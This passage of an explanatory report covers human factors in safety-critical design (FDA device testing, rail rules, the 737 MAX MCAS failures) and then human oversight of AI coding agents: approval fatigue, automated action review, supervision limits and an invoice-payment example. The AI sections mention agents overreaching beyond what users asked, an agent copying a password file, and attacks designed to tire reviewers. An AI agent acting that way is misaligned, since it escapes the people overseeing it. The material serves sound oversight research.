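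Redesign can't prevent every error. In another of the FDA's examples, several people skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger to test their blood with a meter. They have read the warning and know about the risk of infection, but say "that's just not how I do it." The FDA would accept the remaining risk because the meter's benefits outweigh it and changing the meter probably wouldn't help.

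The 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If nurses use a pump in hospital, patients use it at home and technicians maintain it, the manufacturer needs at least 45 participants. The figure of 15 is based on a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, in which 60 people tried some software. Samples of 15 people found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. Samples of five found 86% on average, but one sample found only 55%.

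These percentages don't mean that 15 people will reveal 97% of dangerous errors. If a proportion *p* of users would make a particular error, and each user's result is independent, then

chance that at least one of *n* participants makes the error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Users who would make the error | Chance of seeing it with 15 participants |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 79% |
| 1 in 20 | 54% |
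| 1 in 100 | 14% |

A manufacturer would need about 300 participants for a 95% chance of seeing an error that 1 user in 100 makes. If all 15 participants in a test do a task without error, the true error rate could be as high as 18%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

The FDA describes the test as mainly qualitative, sets no acceptable error rate, and warns that real users differ too much for any formula to give the correct sample size. The test is good at finding a confusing screen but can't show that a fatal mistake is rare, so it makes sense to put a dose limit on the pump even if no participant types the wrong dose.

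### What manufacturers have to show the FDA

Since August 2026 the FDA has used a flowchart to decide how much of this evidence it wants to see before a device goes on sale. A manufacturer changing an existing device first considers whether the change affects the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling. If it does, the manufacturer checks whether the change adds a critical task or affects an existing one. The manufacturer of a new device starts by checking whether it has any critical tasks. If the answer is yes in either case, the manufacturer weighs the complexity of the interface, its safety record and the existing controls to decide whether to submit test results.

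Fiala and Maiorana give two examples involving an implanted infusion pump. Enlarging its drug reservoir changes the labelling but no critical task, so the manufacturer only has to explain why test results are unnecessary. Replacing the doctor's monochrome programming screen with a colour touchscreen affects critical tasks on a complex device with a history of use errors, so it requires a new validation study.

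An earlier draft of the guidance seemed to increase the number of submissions that needed test data. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026), the FDA responded by adding the final question about complexity and history. This gives manufacturers more discretion over what they submit, but Fiala and Maiorana say the standard for the testing itself is the same whatever the FDA asks to see.

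One of their examples shows a possible gap. A company improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut but leaves the screen unchanged, so it needs to submit only a short summary. Yet doctors may search less carefully once the algorithm misses fewer lesions, which would change their job even though the buttons and labels stayed the same. This would be another case of Endsley's automation conundrum.

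The FDA issued the current edition of the main guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), in August. The consultancy Research Collective reports that the new edition updates the definitions and moves the advice on documentation to the separate guidance on submissions. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) finds that the core expectations, including those on critical tasks and testing with each group of users, are unchanged. Both editions are recommendations, so a manufacturer can use another method that satisfies the law.

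### Interface rules for railways

US rail regulators write many of the operator's needs into the design rules. *Appendix E to Part 236* of the Code of Federal Regulations covers computer-based signalling and train control, including systems that brake a train automatically if the driver doesn't. It also counts anyone who repairs or maintains the equipment as an "operator", so designers have to consider technicians as well as drivers.

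Under the appendix, designers must address reduced situational awareness and over-reliance. They must give operators something active to do, spread the workload evenly and avoid distractions. The system must warn operators before they need to act and promptly inform them of what the automation is doing, why, and what effect their own actions have had.

The best-known provision requires the system to keep an operator "in-the-loop" for "at least 30 minutes at a time". This sets a minimum length for each period of involvement, but it is easy to misread as a limit on how long the operator may be uninvolved. Read literally, the rule would allow a driver to be active for half an hour and then idle for three hours, because it doesn't say how often the active periods must occur.

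The provision also doesn't define "in-the-loop". If watching alone satisfied the rule, drivers would have to watch for at least as long as Bainbridge thought people could sustain. The requirement for active functions suggests that the regulator wanted drivers to do more than watch, but a maximum period of inactivity would have been clearer.

Other provisions are even more specific. Operators should have to remember no more than three "chunks" of information at a time, and a group of displays should use no more than seven colours. Designers should avoid full QWERTY keyboards. Inspectors can check such rules quickly, but some may not suit every case. For example, safety-critical controls must require more than one action to operate, which prevents accidents with most controls but could delay emergency braking.

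The appendix doesn't specify how much warning a driver needs, so the designer has to assume a figure. Suppose a train travels at 100 km/h and slows by half a metre per second every second when braking. It needs about 770 metres to stop. If the designer assumes that drivers start braking within 15 seconds of a warning, the train could cover another 420 metres before braking, so the warning has to come about 1,190 metres before the stopping point.

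Appendix B of the same rules, on risk assessment, requires railways to document their assumptions about human performance in a form that is easy to compare with experience in service. This is useful because the 15 seconds is partly a guess and drivers may change their behaviour once they get used to the system. Suppose the railway expected 1 response in 1,000 to take longer. After 10,000 warnings, it should have about 10 late responses. If it has 80, the assumption is wrong, and the railway can give earlier warnings or find out what is delaying the drivers.

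If the railway hasn't written down its assumption, it might blame those 80 late responses on careless drivers. It also has to record ordinary responses, not only accidents, because serious accidents are too rare to reveal the problem in time.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing wrote down its assumption about pilots and had evidence against it years before anyone died. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. A high reading from either of two sensors measuring the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) could activate MCAS.

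False readings activated MCAS shortly after take-off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The pilots could stop each movement of the stabiliser with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved it again five seconds later. To stop this permanently, they had to use two cutout switches to turn off the electric trim, the system that moves the stabiliser. The Lion Air crew countered MCAS more than 20 times but did not turn off the electric trim.

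*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains how Boeing assessed this hazard. Aircraft makers rate hazards as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how strict the requirements for design, procedures and training are. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest level. It assumed pilots would readily recognise the movement, correct it immediately and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions.

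Boeing did run simulator tests with pilots, but it simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not the sensor failure that caused it. The pilots in those tests saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. On the accident flights, the false sensor reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and made the airspeed and altitude readings differ between the two sides. The crews had to work out which problem to deal with first. MCAS also moved the stabiliser in repeated bursts, while the failure Boeing expected pilots to recognise was continuous movement.

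Even in a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to unwanted MCAS activation, and called the result "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation Committee (2020). Federal guidelines assumed four seconds. CBS News reports that Boeing had this result in 2012 and mentioned it in six internal reports, but never told the FAA or its customers. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong.

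The first MCAS movement lasted 10 seconds on the Lion Air flight and nine on the Ethiopian one. A pilot who responded in four seconds would have interrupted it less than halfway through, but it would have finished before a pilot who took more than ten seconds responded.

The four-second response was also one of the reasons for the "major" rating, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. This made the assessment circular, because Boeing assumed that pilots would succeed, concluded that the hazard was moderate, and so faced weaker requirements to ensure that they could. Under the FDA's approach, an analyst would have asked what happens if the pilot does nothing. The aircraft crashes, so responding to MCAS would have been a critical task regardless of how quickly pilots were expected to react.

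Accounts differ on whether Boeing repeated its assessment after making MCAS more powerful. Aviation Week describes a finding that Boeing failed to re-run its safety assessments, while the NTSB notes that pilots re-evaluated the preliminary hazard assessments in a simulator and left the rating unchanged. Repeating the same test would not have helped much, because the test left out the false alerts.

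On the flight before the Lion Air accident, the same aircraft had the same fault, and the crew managed it. After MCAS had activated several times, the captain turned off the electric trim and flew on, adjusting the stabiliser by hand. The Ethiopian crew apparently turned it off too, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim and hard to hold level. Pilots could therefore do the job the design gave them, but not reliably. The House Transportation Committee found that pilots were largely unaware that MCAS existed.

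### What changed after the crashes

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. If an assessment of the MAX or another airliner assumed that pilots would respond immediately, the manufacturer should consider every alert the pilots might face and improve the design, procedures or training where needed. The FAA should warn foreign regulators, develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. It should also set standards for systems that help pilots see which problem to deal with first, and require airliners to have them.

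These recommendations address a weakness that a joint study by the FAA and industry identified in 2002. The study found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular aircraft design. Manufacturers had been using assumptions instead.

A law Congress passed in December 2020 will require applicants to show that they have used realistic pilot response times, supported by test data or other technical evidence. This requirement, set out in the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements* and the section that follows it, takes effect only after the government issues a related set of regulations. The FAA also may not certify a new airliner unless its alerting system separates warnings from less urgent messages and helps the crew prioritise, although designs submitted before the law passed are exempt. Congress set a separate timetable for safety improvements to the MAX, which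 starts when the FAA certifies the 737-10. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information about systems that move the flight controls without direct pilot input, according to AviTrader's *FAA implements stricter aircraft certification policy following Boeing 737 MAX crashes* (2023).

The FAA also changed its own rules in August 2024 to standardise safety assessments across aircraft systems, including flight controls, as *Notice 8110.119* notes. When the agency certified the 737 MAX-7, the smallest MAX, in August 2026, it required changes to the flight-control software and the alerting system (FAA, 2026).

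A government review described in AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* found that the FAA still lacked quantifiable data on how pilots react to abnormal situations. Manufacturers will also have to decide whose reactions to measure, because an airline pilot on an ordinary working day may well react more slowly than a test pilot who is expecting a fault. GAMA (2023), an aircraft manufacturers' association, included "representative pilots" among twelve topics for improvement.

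### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

MCAS responded to the reading it received as Boeing had designed it to. Methods that look for broken parts can miss accidents like this, where most parts work but interact dangerously. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such interactions. It treats safety as a problem of control and doesn't require failure probabilities.

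Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, such as an aircraft diving towards the ground. They then draw the system as a set of control loops. Each controller, whether a person, a computer or an organisation, gives commands and receives feedback. Next they take each command and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- The controller doesn't give it when it is needed.
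- The controller gives it when it is harmful.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or continues too long.

The table applies these to two commands on the MAX, with the benefit of hindsight.

| Type | MCAS moves the nose down | Crew turns off the electric trim |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Aircraft is close to a stall and gets no correction | Crew leaves it on while MCAS keeps acting |
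| Given when harmful | Nose isn't too high, but a sensor reading is | Crew loses a quick way to correct a badly out-of-trim aircraft |
| Wrong time or order | MCAS acts after the pilots have already lowered the nose | Crew turns it off before trimming the aircraft back to level |
| Wrong duration | MCAS continues after the nose is low enough | Crew turns it back on while the reading is still false |

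In the last step, analysts work out why a controller might do each of these things. Leveson's explanation centres on the "process model", the controller's representation of the thing it controls, which in a person is a mental model. A process model can be wrong because feedback is missing, late or false, or because the controller misinterprets it.

A crew that leaves the electric trim on may believe that their main problem is unreliable airspeed, because the column is shaking and the airspeed readings disagree. Nobody has told them about MCAS, so their mental model includes nothing that would push the nose down again every time they correct it. The analysis therefore shows that the crew needs to know that MCAS is acting and that the sensors disagree. A reminder to respond promptly would not give them this information. MCAS's process model is also wrong, and comparing the two sensors would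 help to correct it.

Analysts can extend the same diagram to the regulator to find missing feedback that an analysis of the cockpit alone would not show. The FAA controlled Boeing by approving its designs, but the ten-second result never reached the FAA.

The method's main weakness is that it doesn't show which unsafe commands are likely or how well people will cope with them. Analysing a large system can produce hundreds of scenarios, and two teams may draw its control loops differently. Analysts might have written "crew turns off the trim too late" without knowing whether four seconds was too late. To find out, they would still have needed a simulator test with all the alerts switched on.

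### Comparing the approaches

Cost depends heavily on the size of the system, so the entries below are rough judgements.

| Approach | Main cost | Flexibility | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA risk analysis and user tests | Recruiting at least 15 people per group, and retesting after changes | High: applies to a blood lancet or a complex pump | Rare errors, and frequent errors that each do little harm |
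| Rail interface rules | Low for simple checks, higher for task analysis and service records | Low: detailed rules can become outdated | Problems the rule-makers didn't foresee |
| Assumed pilot response, as used for MCAS | Very low until the assumption proves wrong | High, but with little evidence required | Confusion, surprise and slow diagnosis |
| System-Theoretic Process Analysis | Skilled analysts' time | High: works on early designs and organisations | How often people will fail, and which scenarios matter most |

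The methods work best in combination. STPA is well suited to finding unsafe actions before the system is built. Analysts can then use severity to separate the serious ones from the trivial, as long as they assume that the person fails. User tests show whether the interface is confusing, and service records can reveal errors too rare to appear in a test of 15 people. Fixed rules are useful for requirements that designers should never have to rediscover, such as warning operators before they need to act.

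A small manufacturer may not be able to afford all of this. It could start by listing every point where its safety case relies on a person, what that person is assumed to do, and how quickly. Boeing's list would have included the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing could have tested this properly by giving a few airline pilots one false sensor reading in a simulator.

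All of these methods except service records have more trouble catching slow changes in the operator. A validation test may last an afternoon, with training still fresh, so it can't show whether nurses will keep checking the dose after a year of the pump rejecting every mistake.

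## Locating the points where people overseeing AI agents need support

Someone overseeing an AI agent can stop checking its work within a single session, because many agents ask for approval dozens of times, whereas a nurse might take a year to stop checking a reliable pump. Most of the evidence on how people oversee agents comes from software developers, who were the first to use them heavily, for tasks such as finding a bug, changing the code and testing the result.

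### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers oversaw agents in four ways. They set limits on the agent before it started, planned the task with it, watched it run and reviewed the result.

An agent may stop to ask permission for an action, such as deleting a folder or contacting a website. The user sees the command and approves or rejects it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts. Many researchers and companies worry about "approval fatigue", in which people who have approved many requests stop reading them.

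A high approval rate doesn't prove that anyone is tired, because most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of how OpenAI staff use Codex, the company's coding agent. Of 10,000 actions, 720 went outside the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely, and would have needed a person's approval. A second AI model reviewed them instead and rejected seven. If it was right about all 720, a perfectly attentive person would have approved 99% of them.

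An experiment by Anthropic is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

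The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also used the result to support a change to its own product. Fatigue can't fully explain the misses, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

Approval prompts may be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had let the agent act without asking in 80 of these, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

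Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands, without close review. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43% among the others. It was almost the same as the overall figure, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code.

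The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, an adjustment that matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. People reported their own habits, and the sample doesn't represent all developers. Still, the results give a company little reason to expect that a course on the dangers of agents would fix its approval process.

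### Shortcuts

Trębacz and colleagues describe three ways users respond to too many prompts. Some give the agent full access to their computer. Others write standing rules that are far too broad, such as allowing any command that begins with "python", which can run almost any program. The rest keep approving requests they don't fully understand. In Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

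Deadlines also put pressure on people overseeing agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, finds that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. A company could therefore be wrong to treat past approvals as evidence that a user wants the agent to have more freedom.

Developers also take shortcuts when reviewing results. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although tests only reveal the problems they cover. Wu and colleagues found that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did. A developer who reads only the finished code might never learn that the agent copied a password file while working.

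Rules that users wrote themselves blocked fewer unwanted actions than ordinary approval prompts did in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment on agents that do more than the user asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules, 15 ran automatically, and users approved the other 133 after a rule required the agent to ask them.

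Attackers could exploit this weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind on potential attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent has to do their own work while checking the agent's. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and its repeated requests encourage quick, habitual answers. The user also gets less practice at the work itself, and that practice builds the judgement needed for oversight.

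They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies may use people's approvals to train or evaluate their agents. If tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, training on those approvals could produce more such plans and make careful review even less likely.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue, but a tired person can recover with rest. The evidence of lasting skill loss comes mainly from other uses of AI and automation, such as writing essays, and from users' own reports. A study would need to follow overseers for months to show how much skill they lose by supervising agents.

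Mitchell and colleagues recommend changes for developers and deployers. Developers could have users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. They could also group related actions so that users can judge them together, and use software to check anything that doesn't require judgement. Deployers could schedule breaks, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding people for how much they approve. They could also make sure that whoever approves an output doesn't benefit from it.

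Some of these measures have drawbacks. Managers could look for falling review times as a sign of fatigue, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Users may also dislike systems that make them think harder.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions. Another objection is that clearer explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that explanations can help, but point out that a tired person may not read them and that better software can't shorten a shift.

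### The case for fewer interventions

The opposing view is that people don't need to approve every action as long as they can step in at the right moments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) supports this with data from Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way, and argues that laws shouldn't require a person to approve every action.

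Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans it shows them. In a survey in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users wanted agents to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted check-ins only when something risky or unexpected happened. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds. The second reviewer nominally provides more oversight but is more likely to approve a malicious action among the routine ones.

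This is a good case against constant prompts, but weaker evidence that interruptions keep people safe. Users often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and they most commonly interrupted Claude to supply missing technical information or corrections. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Software is also unusually easy to test before anyone relies on it.

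In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers rejected only six of the 116 it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. People add very little by reviewing commands alongside auto mode, but they may add much more by noticing that the agent has misunderstood the task, which was the most common reason for intervening in Wu and colleagues' survey.

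Willison (2026), an independent commentator on AI software, agrees that constant approvals don't work but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. Willison would rather limit which data and tools the agent can reach. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Mitchell and colleagues would also reserve people's attention for decisions that need it, so the two sides agree about prompts more than it first appears. They differ over what else the person needs. If an agent asks for help only twice a day, the user is less tired but knows less about what the agent has been doing. Fewer interventions will work only if each one gives the user enough information to catch up and the user still has the skill to judge the answer.

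### Singapore's framework

In January 2026 Singapore announced a governance framework for AI agents, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May. It accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale, and advises organisations to require approval at significant checkpoints:

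- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data.
- Irreversible actions, such as making payments or permanently deleting data.
- Unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal.
- Anything else the user wants to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. Simple actions may need only a yes or no, but a user may do better to edit a complicated plan. For high-risk actions, the organisation can ask for a written reason whether the user approves or rejects. This is fairer than requiring a report only from people who overrule the system, because neither choice lets the user avoid the extra work.

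IMDA also suggests tracking how often people overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. Response times are probably more useful, because a low override rate may mean either that nobody is reading the requests or that the agent rarely makes mistakes.

One of the framework's case studies comes close to a method for deciding where people are needed. Dayos, a software company, scored every type of IT support request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and someone audits a sample of these every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

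The third question is useful because it can rule out safeguards that exist only on paper. But a review that is feasible in principle may still fail if the engineer has to do forty in one morning.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Researchers who study people controlling several robots estimate the limit with a measure called fan-out:

fan-out = time an agent can run unattended ÷ time it needs from the person + 1.

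Suppose each agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. While one agent is working, the person can attend to four others for 3 minutes each. The fan-out is therefore 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5.

If the person needs 2 more minutes to remember what each agent was doing, every visit takes 5 minutes. The fan-out falls to 12 ÷ 5 + 1 = 3.4, or about 3 agents.

Even this is an upper bound, because the formula assumes that:

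- the agents take turns, so no two ever need the person at once;
- the person has no other work, takes no breaks and never slows down;
- nothing happens in the unattended time that the person should have noticed;
- the time allowed for each visit is enough for a good decision.

The first assumption matters because, if both times vary randomly around averages of 12 and 3 minutes, each of the five agents will wait an average of nearly 4 minutes for the person's attention under a standard queueing model. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that a question the agent could have answered itself may delay one that only a person can answer. The person's spare time may also come in brief, unpredictable gaps. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) notes that most oversight tools assume the user has time for a deliberate inspection, which these gaps don't provide.

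Fan-out rises quickly as unattended runs get longer. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode. A ninefold increase from 12 minutes to 108 would raise the fan-out from 5 to 37. The estimate of 37 is meaningful only if nobody needs to look at an agent for almost two hours.

Careless supervision also increases the number of agents a person seems able to supervise. Someone who approves everything in 30 seconds without reading, for example, seems able to supervise 25. Managers should therefore measure how long a careful review takes rather than how long people currently spend.

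### A screening procedure

Fan-out can show that a person has too much to do, but not which of their tasks matters most. The procedure below shows both by combining parts of the nuclear, medical device and control-loop methods with the six kinds of operator support. It is not an official standard, and no regulator has adopted it.

1. List the system's functions, including those it needs only when something goes wrong.
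2. Find the functions that rely on a person. Include people who never see an approval prompt, such as those who enter data or maintain equipment.
3. Rate how serious the harm would be if that person failed. As with critical tasks in medical devices, don't lower the rating because failure seems unlikely.
4. Compare what the task demands with the information, time, skill, authority and tools the person has, at their real workload.
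5. Rank the gaps, starting with the most serious harm. Where harms are similar, put the largest gap first.
6. Provide the missing support, or change the system so that it no longer relies on that person. Then repeat the earlier steps, because the change may have created new tasks.

The first three steps identify where the system needs a person, and the fourth identifies what that person needs there. A company that skipped the first three might spend money on a better screen for a harmless task.

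### An illustration: paying supplier invoices

In an invented example, a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order and the delivery record, and prepares the payment. It also updates suppliers' details when they write in. A clerk has to approve every payment and every change. The clerk has three hours a day for about 300 payments, or about 36 seconds each.

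The first three steps might produce this table.

| Function | Person relied on | What happens if they fail | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Nobody, because a misread amount won't match the order | | |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Clerk | Payments go to a fraudster | Severe |
| Approve a routine payment | Clerk | The company pays a small invoice twice | Minor |
| Approve a large or unusual payment | Clerk | The company loses a large sum | Severe |
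| Stop the agent if it malfunctions | Finance manager | Hundreds of wrong payments go out | Severe |

Suppose a fraudster poses as a supplier and emails a new account number. An AI agent asks a clerk to approve the change, and the clerk sees a valid account number and a familiar company name. Updating bank details and paying an invoice are both normal actions, but together they would send the money to the fraudster. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information a person needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

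In the fourth step, the company compares what each task demands with what the person has.

| Function | What the person needs | What they have |
|---|---|---|
| Change bank details | Proof that the supplier made the request, and 10 minutes to phone them | An account number and 36 seconds |
| Stop the agent | A prompt warning and a working stop control | A stop control, but no warning |
| Approve a large or unusual payment | The order, the delivery record and 5 minutes | The invoice and 36 seconds |
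| Approve a routine payment | The same documents and 2 minutes | The invoice and 36 seconds |

The rows are in order of priority. The first three harms are all severe, so their order depends on the size of the gap. The clerk has no way to tell a false request from a real one, while the manager can at least stop the agent after noticing a problem. The order is a judgement, and another analyst might reasonably swap the second and third rows.

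Routine payments come last even though they produce nearly all the prompts. The company would probably have started with them if it had asked the clerk what was most annoying. It might also have done so if it had counted errors, because bank details change only a few times a week and so leave few chances for error.

The company should take away the agent's permission to change bank details and give the job to an employee who has time to phone the supplier, using a number already on file and not the one in the email. The company would still rely on a person, but that person could find out whether the request is real, which the clerk couldn't do even with more training.

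The company can rely less on the manager during a malfunction if its payment system enforces a daily limit. IMDA describes a similar control at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose agent runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a maximum for the total bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the agent's authority. The invoice company could also alert the manager well before the agent reaches the limit.

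The clerk's problem is mainly time. Checking 300 routine payments properly would take ten hours. The company could let the agent pay any invoice below a set amount that matches the order and the delivery record. If 270 of the 300 qualify, the clerk has 6 minutes for each of the other 30. The prompt should show the documents and the reason the agent stopped.

The result resembles a pattern in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), in which a system sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. It blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar principle for the company's own use of its coding agent.

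The company then has to repeat the procedure. Automatic payments now rely on the warehouse worker who records deliveries, because nobody else will notice if the goods never arrived. A dishonest supplier could split a large invoice into several small ones, so the company also needs a limit on the total paid to each supplier. The clerk no longer sees ordinary invoices and may gradually lose a sense of what they look like. Checking a few by hand each day would help, but the clerk will have time only if the company doesn't fill the saved hours with other work.

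### Harms to rights

The harm ratings in the invoice example measure what the company could lose. Suppose the agent also puts suspicious invoices on hold until the clerk reviews them, and it flags invoices from new or foreign suppliers more often. A three-week delay costs the company nothing and may even help its cash flow, so it would get the lowest rating. But the delay might leave a self-employed supplier unable to pay the rent, and the agent might be treating some suppliers unfairly because of where they come from. IMDA lists biased selection of suppliers among the risks of agents.

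This kind of harm is hard to compare with a lost payment because there is no agreed amount of money that equals an act of discrimination. The harm may also be a pattern across hundreds of cases that each look reasonable to the clerk, and people can't complain about decisions they don't know about.

Recruitment raises the same problem. X0PA, another company in IMDA's framework, sells agents that help employers hire. It has people approve shortlists and final selections, and trains recruiters to recognise that the agents may misinterpret unusual careers. People therefore make the decisions that matter most, but a recruiter who looks only at the highest-ranked applicants won't notice someone the agent ranked too low. The recruiter also needs to see a sample of the applicants the agent would reject.

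Rough scoring, as in Canada's directive on automated decisions, can still help an agency decide which systems to examine first. It becomes dangerous if a low score for unfairness lets a company offset that unfairness against savings elsewhere.

It would be safer to assess such harms separately from the main scale. Any function that could discriminate against people or deny them something they are legally owed would get a full review, whatever its other ratings. Reviewers would ask who is affected, whether those people would find out, and whether anyone could correct the decision in time.

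The drawback is that many functions affect somebody's rights in some way, so someone still has to decide which are most urgent. The people affected should have a say because they know how a mistake would harm them. The invoice company, for example, could ask its smallest suppliers how long they can wait for payment. It could then notify suppliers as soon as it holds an invoice, let a named employee release the money the same day, and compare each month how often different groups of suppliers have their invoices held.

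## Testing whether the support works

The invoice company has given its clerk more time and better documents, but it doesn't yet know whether the clerk catches more bad invoices. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which a list of improvements can't show. A company needs to test the person and the system together before relying on them, and keep checking afterwards because both will change.

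### Integrated system validation

Nuclear regulators have one of the most thorough tests of this kind. In integrated system validation, trained crews take a simulated plant through difficult events, using its real displays, procedures and staffing levels. Designers have already checked each screen against guidelines by this stage, but a crew may still be unable to do the whole job even if every screen passed.

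NRC guidance has many rules to keep the test realistic and unbiased. The people who run it can't have worked on the design. The simulator has to reproduce the control room closely, including its noise and any delay before data reach the screen. Crews should resemble the plant's future operators, so the company can't pick its best performers. The crews train until their performance stops improving, but not on the scenarios in the test. The company also can't fill the test with textbook accidents, or drop a scenario because it would be hard to run.

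For a burst steam generator tube, the measures might look like this. The examples are invented.

| What testers measure | Example |
|---|---|
| The plant | Whether pressure stays within its limits |
| The crew's tasks | How long the crew takes to seal off the damaged generator, and which steps it misses or gets wrong |
| Situation awareness | Whether the crew notices a valve that the testers left in the wrong position |
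| Workload | How much mental effort the operators report afterwards |

NuScale, a US company that designs small reactors, tests crews with hidden faults like the misplaced valve, as described in its *Human Factors Engineering Verification and Validation Implementation Plan* (2024). It uses them because testers can watch the crew's response without stopping the simulation to ask questions. It also varies how long the plant runs normally before anything happens, so that crews don't sit waiting for an emergency.

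The company has to set a criterion for each measure in advance and say whether missing it means failure or only helps to explain the results. Otherwise it would be tempted to accept whatever the crews managed. The criterion can come from an engineering calculation, an existing system, many earlier systems or expert judgement. A calculation is the most convincing source where one exists. If the generator must be sealed off within 30 minutes to prevent a release, a crew that takes 35 has failed, however well it worked together. Situation awareness has no such limit, so its criterion will usually depend more on experts.

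### Twelve reactors and three operators

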